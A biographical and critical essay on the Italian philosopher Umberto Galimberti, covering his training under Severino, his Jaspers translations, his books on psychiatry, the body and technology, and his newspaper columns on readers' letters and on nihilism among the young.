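# Umberto Galimberti: philosopher, translator of Jaspers and newspaper columnist

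## Studies in Milan and Basel, and the translations of Jaspers (1960–1978)

Umberto Galimberti, born in Monza in 1942, is an Italian philosopher who taught at Ca' Foscari University of Venice and became one of Italy's best-known newspaper columnists on philosophy. He translated the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, trained in the psychology of Carl Gustav Jung, and has written about madness, technology and the unhappiness of the young for readers who mostly have no training in philosophy. In 2018 he presented a book made from letters to his Saturday column in D, the women's supplement of la Repubblica, according to VareseNews' *Galimberti e il nichilismo attivo* (2018). In February 2024 he sold out the theatre in Varese with a lecture on the "I" and the "we", according to VareseNews' *Dall'antica Grecia all'IA, l'Io e il Noi di Umberto Galimberti* (2024). He appeals to the public partly because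 he puts a vague unease into words. In Crosato's interview *Manca il pensiero sul futuro* (2014), he said that young people are unwell but cannot name what they suffer from, and that they have lost the future because they can no longer picture it.

### A degree under Severino

Galimberti finished classical secondary school in 1960 and enrolled in philosophy at the Catholic University of Milan. In 1963 he won a scholarship and began attending the University of Basel alongside his Milan courses, continuing until 1965. He graduated that year with a thesis on "The Philosophical Logic of Karl Jaspers". The dates come from a publisher's biography, Herder's *Umberto Galimberti*, which is weaker evidence than a university register, though they are consistent with each other.

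The thesis title matches the subtitle of Jaspers's *Von der Wahrheit* ("On Truth"), a very long book from the late 1940s. "Logic" there means the study of the different senses in which something can be true for a person, and has little to do with rules of inference. Something can be correct for anyone who checks it, for instance, or true as a conviction that someone lives by. This was a slightly odd subject to bring to the thesis supervisor, Emanuele Severino, who believed that truth in the full sense is one and cannot be denied.

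Severino, born in Brescia in 1929, had written his own degree thesis on Heidegger and metaphysics. He started teaching at the Catholic University in 1954 and became full professor of moral philosophy there in 1962 (Brino, 2024, *Emanuele Severino*). He published the article "Ritornare a Parmenide" ("Return to Parmenides") in 1964 and a long postscript to it in 1965. Galimberti was therefore his student in the years when Severino made public the doctrine that brought him fame and led to the loss of his post.

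The doctrine starts from Parmenides, the early Greek thinker who held that being is and that non-being is not. Common sense holds that a log burning in a fire was once nothing, exists now, and will be nothing again after the fire. Severino argues that this is a contradiction, because the log is something, and whoever thinks there is a time when it is nothing thinks that, at that time, something is nothing. Saying that the log has being only *while* it exists does not remove the contradiction, because it still grants a time at which the thing and nothing are the same. Since a contradiction cannot be real, Severino concludes that the log never was nothing and never will be. The same holds for every other thing, even a gesture or a passing mood, so all things are eternal. On this view, what people call change is eternal things coming into view and going out of view, as the sun does at the horizon.

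An Aristotelian will object that the log turns into ash, not into nothing. Severino answers that the log's being a log has still gone, and that this too was not nothing. The Dominican Battista Mondin objected that Severino had given each single thing the eternity and unchangeability that belong only to being, and that everyday experience contradicts him. Severino's conclusion is hard to avoid if "being is not nothing" applies to each thing separately and at all times. But someone who restricts the principle to being as a whole, or to things for as long as they exist, can reject the argument from the outset.

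Severino uses "nihilism" to mean the belief that things come from nothing and return to it. He finds it throughout Western thought, among believers as much as atheists. When Galimberti writes about the young, he mostly uses the word in a sense that comes from Nietzsche, for the condition in which the highest values have lost their force and life has no given purpose. A cheerful person with firm values and a busy life is still a nihilist in Severino's sense if she thinks she was once nothing.

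Heidegger had already described the history of the West as a decline, in which philosophers after Socrates and Plato attended to particular beings and forgot being, until technology turned everything into material for a will to power. Severino kept this long history but accused the West of a different error. Heidegger insisted on the difference between being and beings. Brino explains that for Severino, beings *are* only because being is, and no such difference can be the starting point. Severino's history also ends in technology, because people who believe that things can be brought out of nothing and returned to it will want the power to do both. In a 2005 book he applied this idea to the biblical temptation. He argued that the real temptation is to be persuaded that one is dust and then to seek rescue in more power, whether by allying with God or by taking God's place, whereas the usual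 reading is that human beings sin by wanting to become God.

This was awkward for a Catholic university, because if no thing was ever nothing, God could not have created things out of nothing. In the 1964 article, Severino had already attacked his neo-scholastic colleagues, who argued from the changing world to an unchanging God. He wrote that they begin by taking being as "what is, when it is", and so shut themselves off from the eternal that they hope to reach. According to the obituary in Quotidiano di Ragusa, Cornelio Fabro examined Severino's books at length for the Church, which declared Severino's thought irreconcilable with Christianity in 1969. Severino therefore had to leave the university.

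Severino perhaps left less suddenly than short accounts suggest, since Brino's bibliography includes a volume of recollections of the courses he gave in Milan in the academic year 1969–70. In 1970 he moved to the chair of theoretical philosophy in Venice, where he helped to found the faculty of letters and philosophy. Several of his pupils, including Galimberti, later taught there. Galimberti had taken his degree four years before the Church's ruling, but the affair explains why the school that formed around Severino was Venetian.

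### Basel, and whether Jaspers taught him

In a 2021 essay on the philosopher Gianni Vattimo, Galimberti says that he visited Jaspers, who was by then retired and in his eighties. The visits matter because Galimberti went on to translate him. Many short biographies call Galimberti a pupil of Jaspers, but he can hardly have been one in the ordinary sense, because Jaspers gave his last course of lectures at Basel in 1961, two years before Galimberti won the scholarship. Herder's wording, that Galimberti "came into contact" with Jaspers, is more careful.

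Basel is in Switzerland, but some biographies place these stays in Germany, perhaps because Jaspers had made his career at Heidelberg. He worked there as a psychiatrist from 1909, taught psychology from 1913 and moved to philosophy in 1919. The Nazi regime barred him from teaching in 1937, mainly because his wife, Gertrud Mayer, was Jewish. Falappa gives this outline in *Sul confine della verità* (2016) and adds that disappointment with post-war Germany drove Jaspers to Basel, where he died in 1969. Galimberti's own book *Filosofia e biografia* (2005), which Luca Grecchi edited for the Pistoia publisher Petite Plaisance, is a source for his side of the story.

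### Existence, limit situations and transcendence

Galimberti went to Basel for Jaspers's philosophy, which centres on the individual person. Kant had asked what must be true of any mind for it to experience a world. Jaspers applied this question to particular lives instead of minds in general, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Jaspers* treats his work as a transformation of Kant.

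Jaspers distinguishes two ways of being a person. *Dasein*, "being-there", is the person as a fact, with a body, needs and a temperament that a science can describe. *Existenz*, "existence", is the same person as someone who chooses. Miano (2019), in *A 50 anni dalla scomparsa di Karl Jaspers*, describes existence as being-there that has made a leap and become capable of freedom. While being-there either is or is not, existence is a possibility, and with each decision a person moves towards being or away from it. A person who makes the leap still remains in the world, because someone who wanted absolute freedom and refused to recognise himself in any actual life would have nowhere to exist.

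A limit situation is one that nobody can change or see past. People can move house, find other work or recover from an infection, but they must die, and they cannot live without suffering, struggle or guilt. More knowledge does not help, because there is nothing further to find out. A person can look away from the situation or take it on as his own, and Jaspers holds that people become themselves by taking it on.

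Jaspers had personal reasons for thinking so. Matthias Bormuth, writing in the same journal forum as Miano, recalls that doctors found lung disease in the young Jaspers and told him he would not live past thirty, though he lived to eighty-six. Jaspers counted physical and mental illness among the limit situations at the centre of his *Psychology of Worldviews* (1919), which Hannah Arendt called the first book of the German philosophy of existence. When an editor asked him to look at the late poems of Friedrich Hölderlin, who went mad, Jaspers disagreed with other psychiatrists of the time. He thought the poet's growing vulnerability had for a time helped the great hymns, before his final collapse. Galimberti would take up the idea that a disturbed mind may have insight, and is more than a damaged one, in his own work on psychiatry.

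Transcendence is harder to define, and Jaspers meant it to be. A person who takes his freedom seriously notices that he did not give it to himself. Jaspers writes that we are present in and through the world, but that we are ourselves, and free, through transcendence. He offers no proof of transcendence, and it never becomes an object anyone could inspect. People encounter it only in what he calls ciphers. A landscape, a myth, a work of art or even the failure of a person's own plans becomes a cipher when someone reads it as pointing beyond itself. Another person may read the same thing differently, or see nothing in it. Philosophical faith, the subject of a shorter book that Galimberti also translated, is trust in transcendence without the backing of a revelation or a church.

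None of this happens to a person alone. Miano stresses Jaspers's account of communication, in which two people who cannot be replaced by anyone else meet as equals, and neither can be himself unless the other wants to be himself too. This has little to do with exchanging information or getting on well. Jaspers calls love at its highest a "loving struggle", in which each questions the other, puts everything at the other's disposal and gives up any wish to win. The two must remain separate people. This requires solitude, which Jaspers distinguishes from the mere withdrawal of isolation, because only someone who can be alone has a self to bring. He applies the same standard to philosophy and concludes that a philosopher's failure to communicate is a sign that his thought is untrue.

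Galimberti was preparing a thesis on Jaspers under Severino, who could not have accepted Jaspers's view that truth has to be proved in conversation with others. If Severino's argument holds, it holds whether or not it persuades anyone else.

### Vattimo's Heidegger

In a 2021 essay, Galimberti recalled that Severino's system could only be accepted or rejected whole. Everything in it follows from a single principle, so a student who accepts the principle but rejects the eternity of the log has abandoned the whole system.

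In 1964, by the same account, he read Vattimo's book on Heidegger, presumably *Essere, storia e linguaggio in Heidegger*, which had come out the year before. Vattimo worked in Turin, where his teacher Luigi Pareyson had brought Jaspers's existentialism into Italian philosophy. Petrucciani (2023) wrote after Vattimo's death that he had "translated" Heidegger for Italy. Galimberti's two German authors were thus already established in Italian philosophy, through Turin rather than Milan. Vattimo's book could give him a reading of Heidegger independent of Severino's.

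Vattimo is better known for "weak thought", the view that no form of thought can state an absolute truth. He launched the phrase in 1983 in *Il pensiero debole*, a collection he edited with Pier Aldo Rovatti, and people called Severino's philosophy "strong" by contrast. Velotti (2023) points out that the editors themselves warned readers to take the expression only as a metaphor, and it does not mean that arguments should be feeble. La Civiltà Cattolica's *Essere e dintorni* explains it as the recognition that philosophy which affirms an unchanging essence of things, and supposes that we can know it, has lost its authority. Galimberti's reading came nineteen years before the collection, and the influence he acknowledges for 1964 is that of Vattimo as an interpreter of Heidegger, not of weak thought.

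### Schoolteacher and first book

After his degree Galimberti taught in a liceo, an academic secondary school, for a long time according to Brancatisano's report on a talk in Modena, *Galimberti* (2018). In the talk Galimberti recalled that philosophy graduates of his day knew a public competition would follow and that they would soon have a teaching post, whereas philosophy graduates now can be sure they will not teach. He began to teach in Venice in 1976, so he probably did most of his school teaching in the eleven years before that.

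Galimberti published his first book, *Heidegger, Jaspers e il tramonto dell'Occidente* ("Heidegger, Jaspers and the Decline of the West"), in 1975, before he began teaching in Venice. The title recalls Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West*, which compared civilisations to organisms that grow old and die. Galimberti argues instead that the West declines by carrying out its own founding idea, which began when Greek philosophers started to treat being as something that the mind can set before itself and know. Things then counted as real to the extent that people could represent them, and later to the extent that people could control them. In his account, modern science and technology complete this change. He draws on Heidegger for the history of how being was forgotten, and on Jaspers for an account of existence and its relation to transcendence, which objective knowledge leaves out.

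Severino's influence is clear in the scale of this argument, which traces one long error from the Greeks to the machine age. Yet Severino thought that Heidegger shared the error, because Heidegger too believed that things come to be and pass away. By taking Heidegger as a guide, Galimberti was already departing from Severino's system. The paperback publisher Est reissued the book as *Heidegger, Jaspers e il tramonto dell'Occidente* in 1996, and Galimberti published another book on Heidegger in 2020.

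### The translations

Jaspers's main work, *Philosophie*, appeared in three volumes in Berlin in 1932. Galimberti's Italian translation followed forty-five years later. Falappa and Miano use the editions listed below.

| Jaspers's original | Galimberti's version | Publisher and year |
|---|---|---|
| *Philosophie I. Philosophische Weltorientierung* (1932) | *Filosofia 1. Orientazione filosofica nel mondo* | Mursia, Milan, 1977 |
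| *Philosophie II. Existenzerhellung* (1932) | *Filosofia 2. Chiarificazione dell'esistenza* | Mursia, Milan, 1977 |
| *Philosophie III. Metaphysik* (1932) | *Filosofia 3. Metafisica* | Mursia, Milan, 1977 |
| *Philosophie*, all three volumes | *Filosofia* | UTET, Turin, 1978 |
| *Der philosophische Glaube* (1948) | *La fede filosofica* | Raffaello Cortina, Milan, 2005 |

The first volume of *Philosophie* deals with what the sciences can know about the world and the limits of that knowledge. The second covers freedom, communication and limit situations, and the third covers transcendence and its ciphers. UTET published all three in a single hardback of 1,195 pages in its series of philosophical classics, according to the bookseller Di Mano in Mano's entry *Filosofia di Karl Jaspers*.

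In the titles, Galimberti translated *Erhellung*, a lighting-up, as "chiarificazione", which sounds a little more like an explanation. He translated *Dasein* as "esserci", a word Italian readers also know from translations of Heidegger. Heidegger uses *Dasein* for the human being who has an understanding of being, while Jaspers uses it for the bare fact of being there, which existence has to go beyond. Italian readers who come to *Filosofia* from Heidegger therefore have to set aside the meaning they learned from him.

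Short biographies also credit Galimberti with translating *Von der Wahrheit* and Heidegger's essay on the essence of truth. He translated at most a selection of *Von der Wahrheit*. Falappa and Miano both cite D. D'Angelo's Italian edition, which Bompiani published in 2015. Galimberti did not translate the *General Psychopathology*, the psychiatric textbook Jaspers wrote at thirty, but a 2012 reprint of the Italian edition includes an introductory essay by him.

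His *Filosofia* came out as wide interest in Jaspers was fading. Falappa dates the main period of interest from the 1940s to the mid-1970s, and thinks the upheaval of 1968 had already made the philosophy of existence look like the product of a past era. Specialists continued to use the translation. Falappa works from the Mursia volumes, though she warns that she alters existing translations of Jaspers where she sees fit. Miano, writing for the fiftieth anniversary of Jaspers's death, quotes *Philosophie* from the UTET edition and gives its page numbers beside the German ones.

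## Professor in Venice: psychiatry, the body and technology (1976–1999)

Galimberti started at Ca' Foscari in 1976 as a *professore incaricato* of cultural anthropology, teaching the subject without a permanent post. According to carlaita (2026), in *Umberto Galimberti Anestesia*, he did this until 1983 and was then associate professor, the lower of the two permanent ranks, until 1999. A 1980 reform had created the associate rank, partly to give the many *incaricati* permanent posts, so he probably entered it by that route. Festival della Mente's speaker biography, *Umberto Galimberti*, says that he became full professor of philosophy of history in 1999. Biographical notes are less reliable than a staff record, but these two agree on that year.

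### Psychiatry and the patient as object

His first subject in these years was psychiatry. According to *Umberto Galimberti: A Technopessimist Philosopher?* (Lanza and Abrahão, 2025), Jaspers had encouraged him to explore the links between psychopathology and philosophy, which led him to write *Psichiatria e fenomenologia* ("Psychiatry and Phenomenology").

Sources disagree on the book's date, but 1979 is a better date than 1977. Castro (2024), in *A idade da técnica*, cites the eighth edition and gives 1979 for the first. The 1977 date appears in carlaita and in Heos.it's *L'uomo nell'età della tecnica* (2024), but both print the same list of his works and so count as one source. That list also puts *Psiche e techne* in 1998, a year too early.

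Galimberti's argument starts with Descartes, who divided the human being into a thinking mind that takes up no space and a body that takes up space and works like a mechanism. Psychiatry grew up as a branch of medicine, and Galimberti argues that it adopted this division without examining it. Psychiatrists could then look for the illness in the brain or treat the mind as a second kind of thing with its own parts and forces. Either way, they observed the patient from outside, as an object.

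Phenomenological psychiatry describes how a patient experiences the world before explaining the causes of the illness. Suppose a depressed man says that his mornings never end. A clinician may accurately record low mood and slow movements. The phenomenologist first asks how the man experiences time, because someone who no longer feels a future ahead of him has no reason to hurry and nothing to hope for. His slowness then makes sense as part of the world he lives in. The same approach distinguishes the body as a surgeon sees it from the body as a person experiences it, for example when reaching for a cup without measuring the distance.

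Jaspers had distinguished explaining an illness by its causes from understanding it from within, and he thought that some delusions could not be understood in this way. Drawing on Heidegger, however, the Swiss psychiatrist Ludwig Binswanger held that even a psychotic patient lives in a world whose structure others can describe. Galimberti's argument depends on Binswanger's view, because without it the most seriously ill patients would remain objects.

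The complaint had a political side in Italy, where a law of May 1978, associated with the psychiatrist Franco Basaglia, had begun to close the asylums. The complaint does not establish which treatments help. Describing the endless morning cannot show whether a drug will shorten it, and a hallucination caused by a tumour requires surgery. Castro points out that the founders of phenomenological psychology wanted to examine the assumptions behind experimental work, never to invalidate it.

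### The body in Western culture

In *Il corpo* ("The Body", 1983), Galimberti extends the charge from psychiatry to the West as a whole. He traces the problem back past Descartes to Plato, for whom the body hinders the soul in its search for truth. In his account, biblical religion then makes the body flesh that needs redemption, modern medicine treats it as an organism to repair, and economics treats it as labour power to hire. Each gives the body a single meaning and measures it against a value outside it, such as salvation, health or output.

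The contrast he draws reflects his years of teaching anthropology. In the societies that anthropologists used to call primitive, he argues, people exchanged meanings through the body, and none of those meanings was final. A scar or a mask could mark rank, debt, kinship and danger at once. He calls this openness "ambivalence", and he thinks the living body still resists every attempt to fix its meaning.

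The contrast is too simple. Small societies also impose fixed meanings on bodies, often by force, and Christianity's teaching that the flesh will be resurrected is hard to reconcile with a history of steady contempt for the body. The book is more persuasive about medicine and work, where people do have to present their bodies as medical cases or hours of labor.

### Jung, Freud and the dictionary

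Galimberti became a full member of the International Association for Analytical Psychology, the professional body of Jungian analysts, in 1985. His biographers do not name the analyst who trained him, but it may have been Mario Trevi. Festival della Mente's *Mario Trevi* calls Trevi the doyen of Italy's Jungian analysts, and Galimberti wrote the presentation for Trevi's 1987 book, which Lai (1988) reviewed in *Mario Trevi, Per uno junghismo critico*. The presentation is evidence that the two men knew each other's work, but not that Trevi trained Galimberti.

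Galimberti took mainly the idea of the symbol from Jung. For Jung, a symbol is the best available expression of something people do not yet know, whereas a sign stands for something they already know, as a road sign stands for a bend. Freud tended to read a dream image as a disguised wish that analysis could name, but Jung thought a symbol might mean more than any translation could convey. Galimberti's book on Jung, *La terra senza il male* (1984), is subtitled "from the unconscious to the symbol".

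Galimberti later described symbols as anticipations of action. In a passage of *Psiche e techne* that Lanza and Abrahão quote, a glass is a container for someone about to drink and a weapon for someone about to attack, because the action a person anticipates determines what the thing is. This account does not need the inherited images that Jung placed in a collective unconscious.

His relation to Freud is more mixed. He cites almost thirty of Freud's works in *Psiche e techne* and accepts the distinction between an instinct, which has a set object, and a drive, which has to find one. He thinks the psyche forms in the interval between the drive and the action. But while psychoanalysts look for the truth about a person in the depths, Galimberti thinks those depths now mostly reflect rules that everyone shares on the surface. As Castro reports it, he also accuses therapists of fighting patients'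 correct feeling that experience is senseless while leaving the senselessness itself alone. This criticism is fair when a clinic returns people to unbearable jobs, but less fair when a patient's despair has lifted and he can now see for himself that his job is pointless and leave it.

Galimberti's *Dizionario di psicologia* (1992) explains the vocabulary of psychology in alphabetical order. It was useful because rival schools in the field use the same word in different senses. In 1999 he proposed to rebuild the discipline itself.

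### The argument of *Psiche e techne*

*Psiche e techne* ("Psyche and Technology", 1999) runs to more than seven hundred pages. In it, Galimberti uses *tecnica* to mean all technical means together with the rationality that governs their use, whose only criteria are function and efficiency. The term covers both an assembly line and the habit of judging everything by whether it works. He rejects the belief that technology is a neutral set of tools that people may use well or badly. The publisher's blurb, reproduced in Di Mano in Mano's *Psiche e techne*, summarises his alternative as "la tecnica funziona" ("technology works"). In this view, technology has no goal beyond working and offers nobody a meaning.

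The main argument has five steps.

1. Humans lack fixed instincts. A young animal largely knows what to eat and what to flee. Human infants mature slowly outside the womb, their drives have no set object, and no particular environment suits the species by nature. Galimberti takes this from the German philosopher and sociologist Arnold Gehlen. He finds it already in Plato's time, in the myth of Epimetheus, who gave all the natural gifts to the animals and had none left for humans.

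2. Technology makes up for the lack. People survive by acting on their surroundings, and through tools and settled procedures they reach the stability that animals have by instinct. In this sense technology is the essence of the human being, because without it there would have been no humans to invent anything else.

3. Once every goal depends on technology, acquiring it becomes the first goal. Ancient techniques were weak, and each served a need that people already had. When the stock of means can serve any goal whatever, a change in quantity becomes a change in kind, a pattern that Galimberti borrows from Hegel. People stop choosing a goal and then looking for the means. They look at the means available and see which goals these allow.

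4. Technology then replaces humans as the subject of history. Nature becomes its stock of material and people become its functionaries. Greek cities were enclosures inside a nature they could not alter, whereas the city now covers the earth and nature survives as an enclosure within it.

5. Ethics can no longer direct technology. Kant judged actions by the will behind them, but a good will does not alter what a chemical does in the atmosphere. Max Weber and later Hans Jonas asked people to answer for the consequences they can foresee. Galimberti replies that technology has made our power to produce effects larger than our power to foresee them.

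Refrigeration illustrates his last step. Engineers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. They meant well and took care over the known dangers, but for decades nobody suspected the gases would damage the ozone layer.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Galimberti supports with Marx's account of money. A farmer sells wheat to buy boots, and money is only the means of exchange. But once people can get boots, bread and a roof only by paying, everyone needs money first, whatever else they want. A merchant now starts with money, buys the wheat and sells it for more money, so the wheat has become the means. Money began as a way of meeting needs but has become a reason for not meeting them, since the merchant may leave the wheat to rot if the price falls too low, even while people nearby go hungry.

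The same argument can be made about technical capacity instead of money. A government that wants good hospitals needs energy, laboratories and computers, and so do its opponents, who would rather have a stronger army. Each side has to put technical capacity first, because without it neither can pursue its other goals.

However, something everyone needs does not necessarily become what everyone wants most. People need air for whatever they do, but hardly anyone lives for it. Money becomes what people want most because they compete for it and can always count whether they have more. Technology does too where states or firms are rivals, but much less obviously in a village that wants a water pump. Galimberti goes further than the analogy with money allows when he says that the age of technology begins once technology serves no purpose at all, "not even profit". That claim fits poorly with Concorde,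 a technical triumph that airlines gave up because it lost money.

Galimberti thinks this change ends alienation for the individual, but not in a hopeful way. Marx's worker could feel estranged from his work because he could picture himself outside it, whereas a functionary of the technical apparatus has no life outside it to imagine and so identifies with his function. Galimberti grants that technological societies offer far more choices than earlier ones did, but he says these choices depend on a person's competence, and the rest of him retreats into private life. There he watches and buys the same things as millions of others, each of them alone.

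Galimberti dates the age of technology to the Nazi extermination camps, because of their organisation more than their cruelty. For the people who ran them, exterminating had come to mean simply working. The example is awkward for him because the camps' efficiency served an ideological goal, and technology is supposed to have made ideology obsolete.

### What he borrowed and what he added

Galimberti acknowledges most of his major intellectual debts in the introduction to *Psiche e techne*. However, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Libri copiati richiamo formale a Umberto Galimberti dall'Università Ca' Foscari*, Ca' Foscari later reprimanded him for failing to cite sources in some of his scholarly texts.

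The first two steps are Gehlen's. Fadini (2017) notes in *L'uomo artificiale* that Gehlen had predecessors, among them Paul Alsberg and José Ortega y Gasset. Gehlen also held that institutions relieve people of decisions they could not bear to make anew every day. Galimberti extends this idea of relief to language and thought, which spare us the trouble of acting, but he drops Gehlen's trust in institutions. In a short later text, summarised by Heos.it, he argues that education, law and politics began as remedies for human weakness and ended up yielding to the demand for efficiency.

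The third step comes from Severino, who argued that if a means is necessary for every goal, obtaining it becomes the real goal and the others become subordinate to it. Galimberti also connects technology with what Severino called nihilism, the belief that things come from nothing and return to it. Severino blamed the Greeks for this belief, but Galimberti blames them less, because they thought of nature as an order that no god had made and no human could change. He places the break at the biblical creation, in which nothingness precedes the world and God wills the world into being and can hand it over to human rule. In his account, Bacon, Descartes and Galileo then pursued science within that religious project. Galimberti's argument does not use the eternity of all things, the central claim of Severino's system.

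Galimberti takes from Heidegger the picture of nature as a stock to be drawn on and of people as material to be used. He opens the introduction with Heidegger's remark that the spread of technology is less disturbing than our being unprepared for it. But Heidegger thought technology was a way of revealing what is, and Galimberti denies that it reveals anything. Castro traces this denial to Galimberti's reading of the Hebrew *emet*, truth as doing what God has commanded, which puts doing ahead of contemplating. Heidegger also said late in life that only a god could save us. Galimberti answers that no help will come from God, because technology grew out of the decay of God's throne.

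Galimberti takes much of the psychology from Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had studied with Heidegger. Anders wrote that people feel inferior to their machines, and that they can now produce far more than they can imagine. A man can press a button that kills a hundred thousand people and feel less than he would at a single funeral. Galimberti calls people in this condition "emotional illiterates". His description of the solitary mass audience also resembles Anders's "mass hermits".

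His own contribution is mainly the combination, along with a proposal that psychology should start from action instead of from a soul or a brain. On this view, consciousness arises when something interrupts a fluent movement, and inner life is what remains once action has given people a place in the world. The proposal continues his oldest theme, the attack on Descartes, but reverses his view of phenomenology. In 1979 he saw phenomenology as the cure for the split between mind and body, but by 1999 he considered it a symptom of that split, a psychology stuck on the side of the mind. Castro thinks he gave up too much in making this change, since a theory built on Gehlen's biology and Freud's drives falls back into the naturalism that phenomenology existed to resist.

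Scholars have received the book unevenly. Castro considers it indispensable to the debate on technology, and a 2006 Portuguese translation brought it readers in Brazil. Yet Lanza and Abrahão point out that none of the sixteen chapters in a 2021 collection on the Italian philosophy of technology mentions Galimberti.

### Whether human choices still count

A reader who accepts all five steps may wonder why anyone should vote, legislate or write a book. Castro asks what human response could be possible if every category through which people understood themselves has failed. He adds that if the failure were complete, Galimberti could not have written *Psiche e techne*, because interpreting an age takes the kind of understanding that Galimberti says has gone. Castro also objects to the idea that language merely relieves us of action. People make promises by signing their names, and laws and treaties,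 which work in this way, sometimes stop machines.

Refrigerants are an example. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons, and they later tightened the limits until production almost ceased. Also in 1987, Italians voted in referendums against nuclear power, and by 1990 the country had shut its reactors. Galimberti was teaching in Venice at the time.

In Galimberti's account, politics still decides things where technology is not yet dominant or leaves gaps, and otherwise administers what technology makes possible. He could therefore reply that industry was able to give up the old refrigerants because chemists had found new ones, and that Italy was able to close its reactors because it could import electricity. This reply has some merit, but if a successful ban only shows that the technical system had room for it, no event could count against his thesis.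 The evidence better fits the more modest claim that institutions can refuse a particular technology but find it very hard to refuse technical growth as such.

Galimberti's own answer is brief and comes in the last two pages of the book, under a heading to the effect that night has not yet fallen. He writes that technology is not yet total, because four fifths of humanity live on technical products but do not yet think in a technical way. This is a strange comfort, since he expects technology to reach these people in time. He goes slightly further in the introduction, where he writes that if people widen their understanding, they will not master technology, but at least it will not happen to them without their knowing it.

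Lanza and Abrahão find more hope in the book. They argue that Galimberti is not a technopessimist, since he values the human capacities to adapt, anticipate and imagine. The passages they quote praise these capacities, but mostly to explain how humans survived at all. Galimberti is much gloomier about the present. He argues that technology was born from foresight, the gift of Prometheus, and ends by taking foresight away. He does not oppose machines, and he finds something pathetic in laments for the past. But in 1999 he had no account of how anyone should act in the world he described, and he offered one at length only later, when he proposed an ethics of the wanderer.

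## Newspaper columns, popular books and the plagiarism case (1987–2011)

Galimberti was already writing for newspapers while he worked on *Psiche e techne*. Short biographies usually say that he wrote for the financial daily Il Sole 24 Ore from 1987 to 1995 and then moved to la Repubblica. These dates are plausible but best treated as approximate, because such biographies copy one another. Herder calls him a journalist for la Repubblica without giving a start date, and the Brazilian institute IHU (2014) described him as a columnist for the paper.

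The letters column appeared in D, the women's magazine that la Repubblica launched in 1996, so it cannot have started in his first year at the paper. It was running by 23 April 2005, the date of the earliest reply discussed here, and according to VareseNews it was still running in February 2018. It is unclear whether it has since ended.

### Two replies to readers

Readers wrote to Galimberti about private troubles, and he tended to answer by discussing history. The letter in *Amore gay. ‘Volo ut sis’, voglio che tu sia quello che sei* (2005) comes from a seventeen-year-old in a small town near Caserta. He is happy with his boyfriend and has recently told his parents he is gay. They are trying to accept it, but he feels guilty because they will never be able to boast to friends about his well-mannered fiancée, the house they are building for him and their clever grandchildren.

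Galimberti begins by distinguishing guilt, which is serious and calls for reparation, from the *feeling* of guilt, which he considers useless and a cover for belief in one's own omnipotence. Someone who thinks that everything would have gone well if he had behaved differently thinks that everything depends on him. Galimberti adds that if the parents cannot enjoy such a considerate son, the loss is theirs. In antiquity, he writes, homosexuality was not a problem, because people cared about love between persons, and this attitude lasted through the Middle Ages until the Counter-Reformation. In his account, nineteenth-century doctors then turned the sin into an illness, and psychoanalysts saw it as arrested development. He ends with a line from Plato's *Symposium* to the effect that where such relationships are thought shameful, the lawmakers are at fault, the rulers are despots and the subjects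 are cowards.

The first half is good advice, but the history is poor. A Church council laid down penalties for sodomy in 1179, Dante put sodomites in hell, and Florence set up a special magistracy to prosecute them in 1432. Pausanias, a guest at the party Plato describes, speaks the line from the *Symposium*, and the main speaker in Plato's *Laws* wants to forbid sex between men. Still, the boy may have been relieved to hear that his parents' unease had a history and was not his doing.

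On 25 February 2012 Galimberti answered a letter, apparently from a separated father, who had concluded that people who choose to have a child with someone can no longer put their own freedom above everything. Galimberti agreed, and defined responsibility as answering for the effects of our actions. He had argued in *Psiche e techne* that this kind of ethics cannot keep up with technology, but the two positions are compatible, since parents can foresee much of what a separation will do to a child.

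Before Christianity, Galimberti wrote, every people put the community above the individual. Plato and Aristotle developed this into the theory that a person is human only as a member of a city, so ethics and politics coincide. Christianity separated the two by giving priority to the individual, which led to the notion of "private life". But every individual action, he argued, has social effects. He gave the example of a doctor who refuses to provide a treatment on grounds of conscience, and asked whether that doctor also takes on the consequences for the patient.

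The Catholic writer Rino Cammilleri attacked the reply in *Quando i grandi filosofi (si) confondono le idee* (2012). He agreed with its conclusion about the child but rejected most of its reasons. He argued that Christianity introduced the idea of the *person*, which covers every human being, and that individualism is a modern, secular heresy. He added that the ancient community excluded slaves and gave women few rights, and that putting the community first meant a man's family and village could be punished for his crime. On the doctor, he replied that conscientious objection concerns abortion, which he does not regard as a medical act, and that objectors rely on the Hippocratic oath rather than their individual conscience.

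Cammilleri is right about the slaves, and this matters because their work gave Aristotle's citizens some of the time they needed to live for the city. But he generalises as much as Galimberti when he says that all pagan peoples practised human sacrifice. Galimberti has the better argument about the doctor. Italy's 1978 abortion law allows doctors to object on grounds of conscience, whatever oath they have sworn, and about seven in ten Italian gynaecologists were objectors at the time. What happens to the patient was therefore a practical question in many hospitals.

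### From the column to the books

Galimberti's popular books use much the same method. He takes something readers already feel or repeat, traces its history, and suggests that the trouble comes from an idea they have never examined. *I miti del nostro tempo* ("The Myths of Our Time", 2009) applies this method to a list of ideas, and he summarised its approach in *L'école valdôtaine* (2010), a schools magazine in the Aosta Valley.

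A myth, in this sense, is an idea that reassures people because they have stopped questioning it. It need not be false. Mothers do love their children, but a mother who believes that maternal love is absolute cannot understand the hatred she sometimes feels. Galimberti distinguishes the myths that individuals build their identity on, such as youth and happiness, from collective ones such as growth, the market and war. He thinks the individual ones are harder to give up, because doubting them means doubting who one is. In his account of the myth of youth, for example, people who no longer believe in an immortal soul transfer its virtues to the body, so diets replace fasts and workouts replace spiritual exercises.

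This is lively, but Galimberti is careless with facts. In 2010 he wrote that Westerners were 20 per cent of humanity and consumed 80 per cent of the earth's resources. In Crosato's 2014 interview he changed the first figure to 17 per cent and kept the second. For energy, at least, 80 per cent was far too high, since by 2010 the rich countries of the OECD used less than half of the world's total. He also told Crosato that intelligence cannot be measured because it has many kinds, including musical and bodily, but psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others. His point that hardly anyone questions economic growth does not depend on the numbers, but a reader cannot easily tell which of his statements he has checked.

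### *L'ospite inquietante* and the distress of the young

His best-known diagnosis is in *L'ospite inquietante. Il nichilismo e i giovani* ("The Disturbing Guest: Nihilism and the Young", 2007). The title refers to Nietzsche's description of nihilism as the uncanniest of all guests. Galimberti restated the argument in *Il disagio dei giovani nell'età del nichilismo* (2020), which opens with the book's claim that young people are unwell even if they do not always know it.

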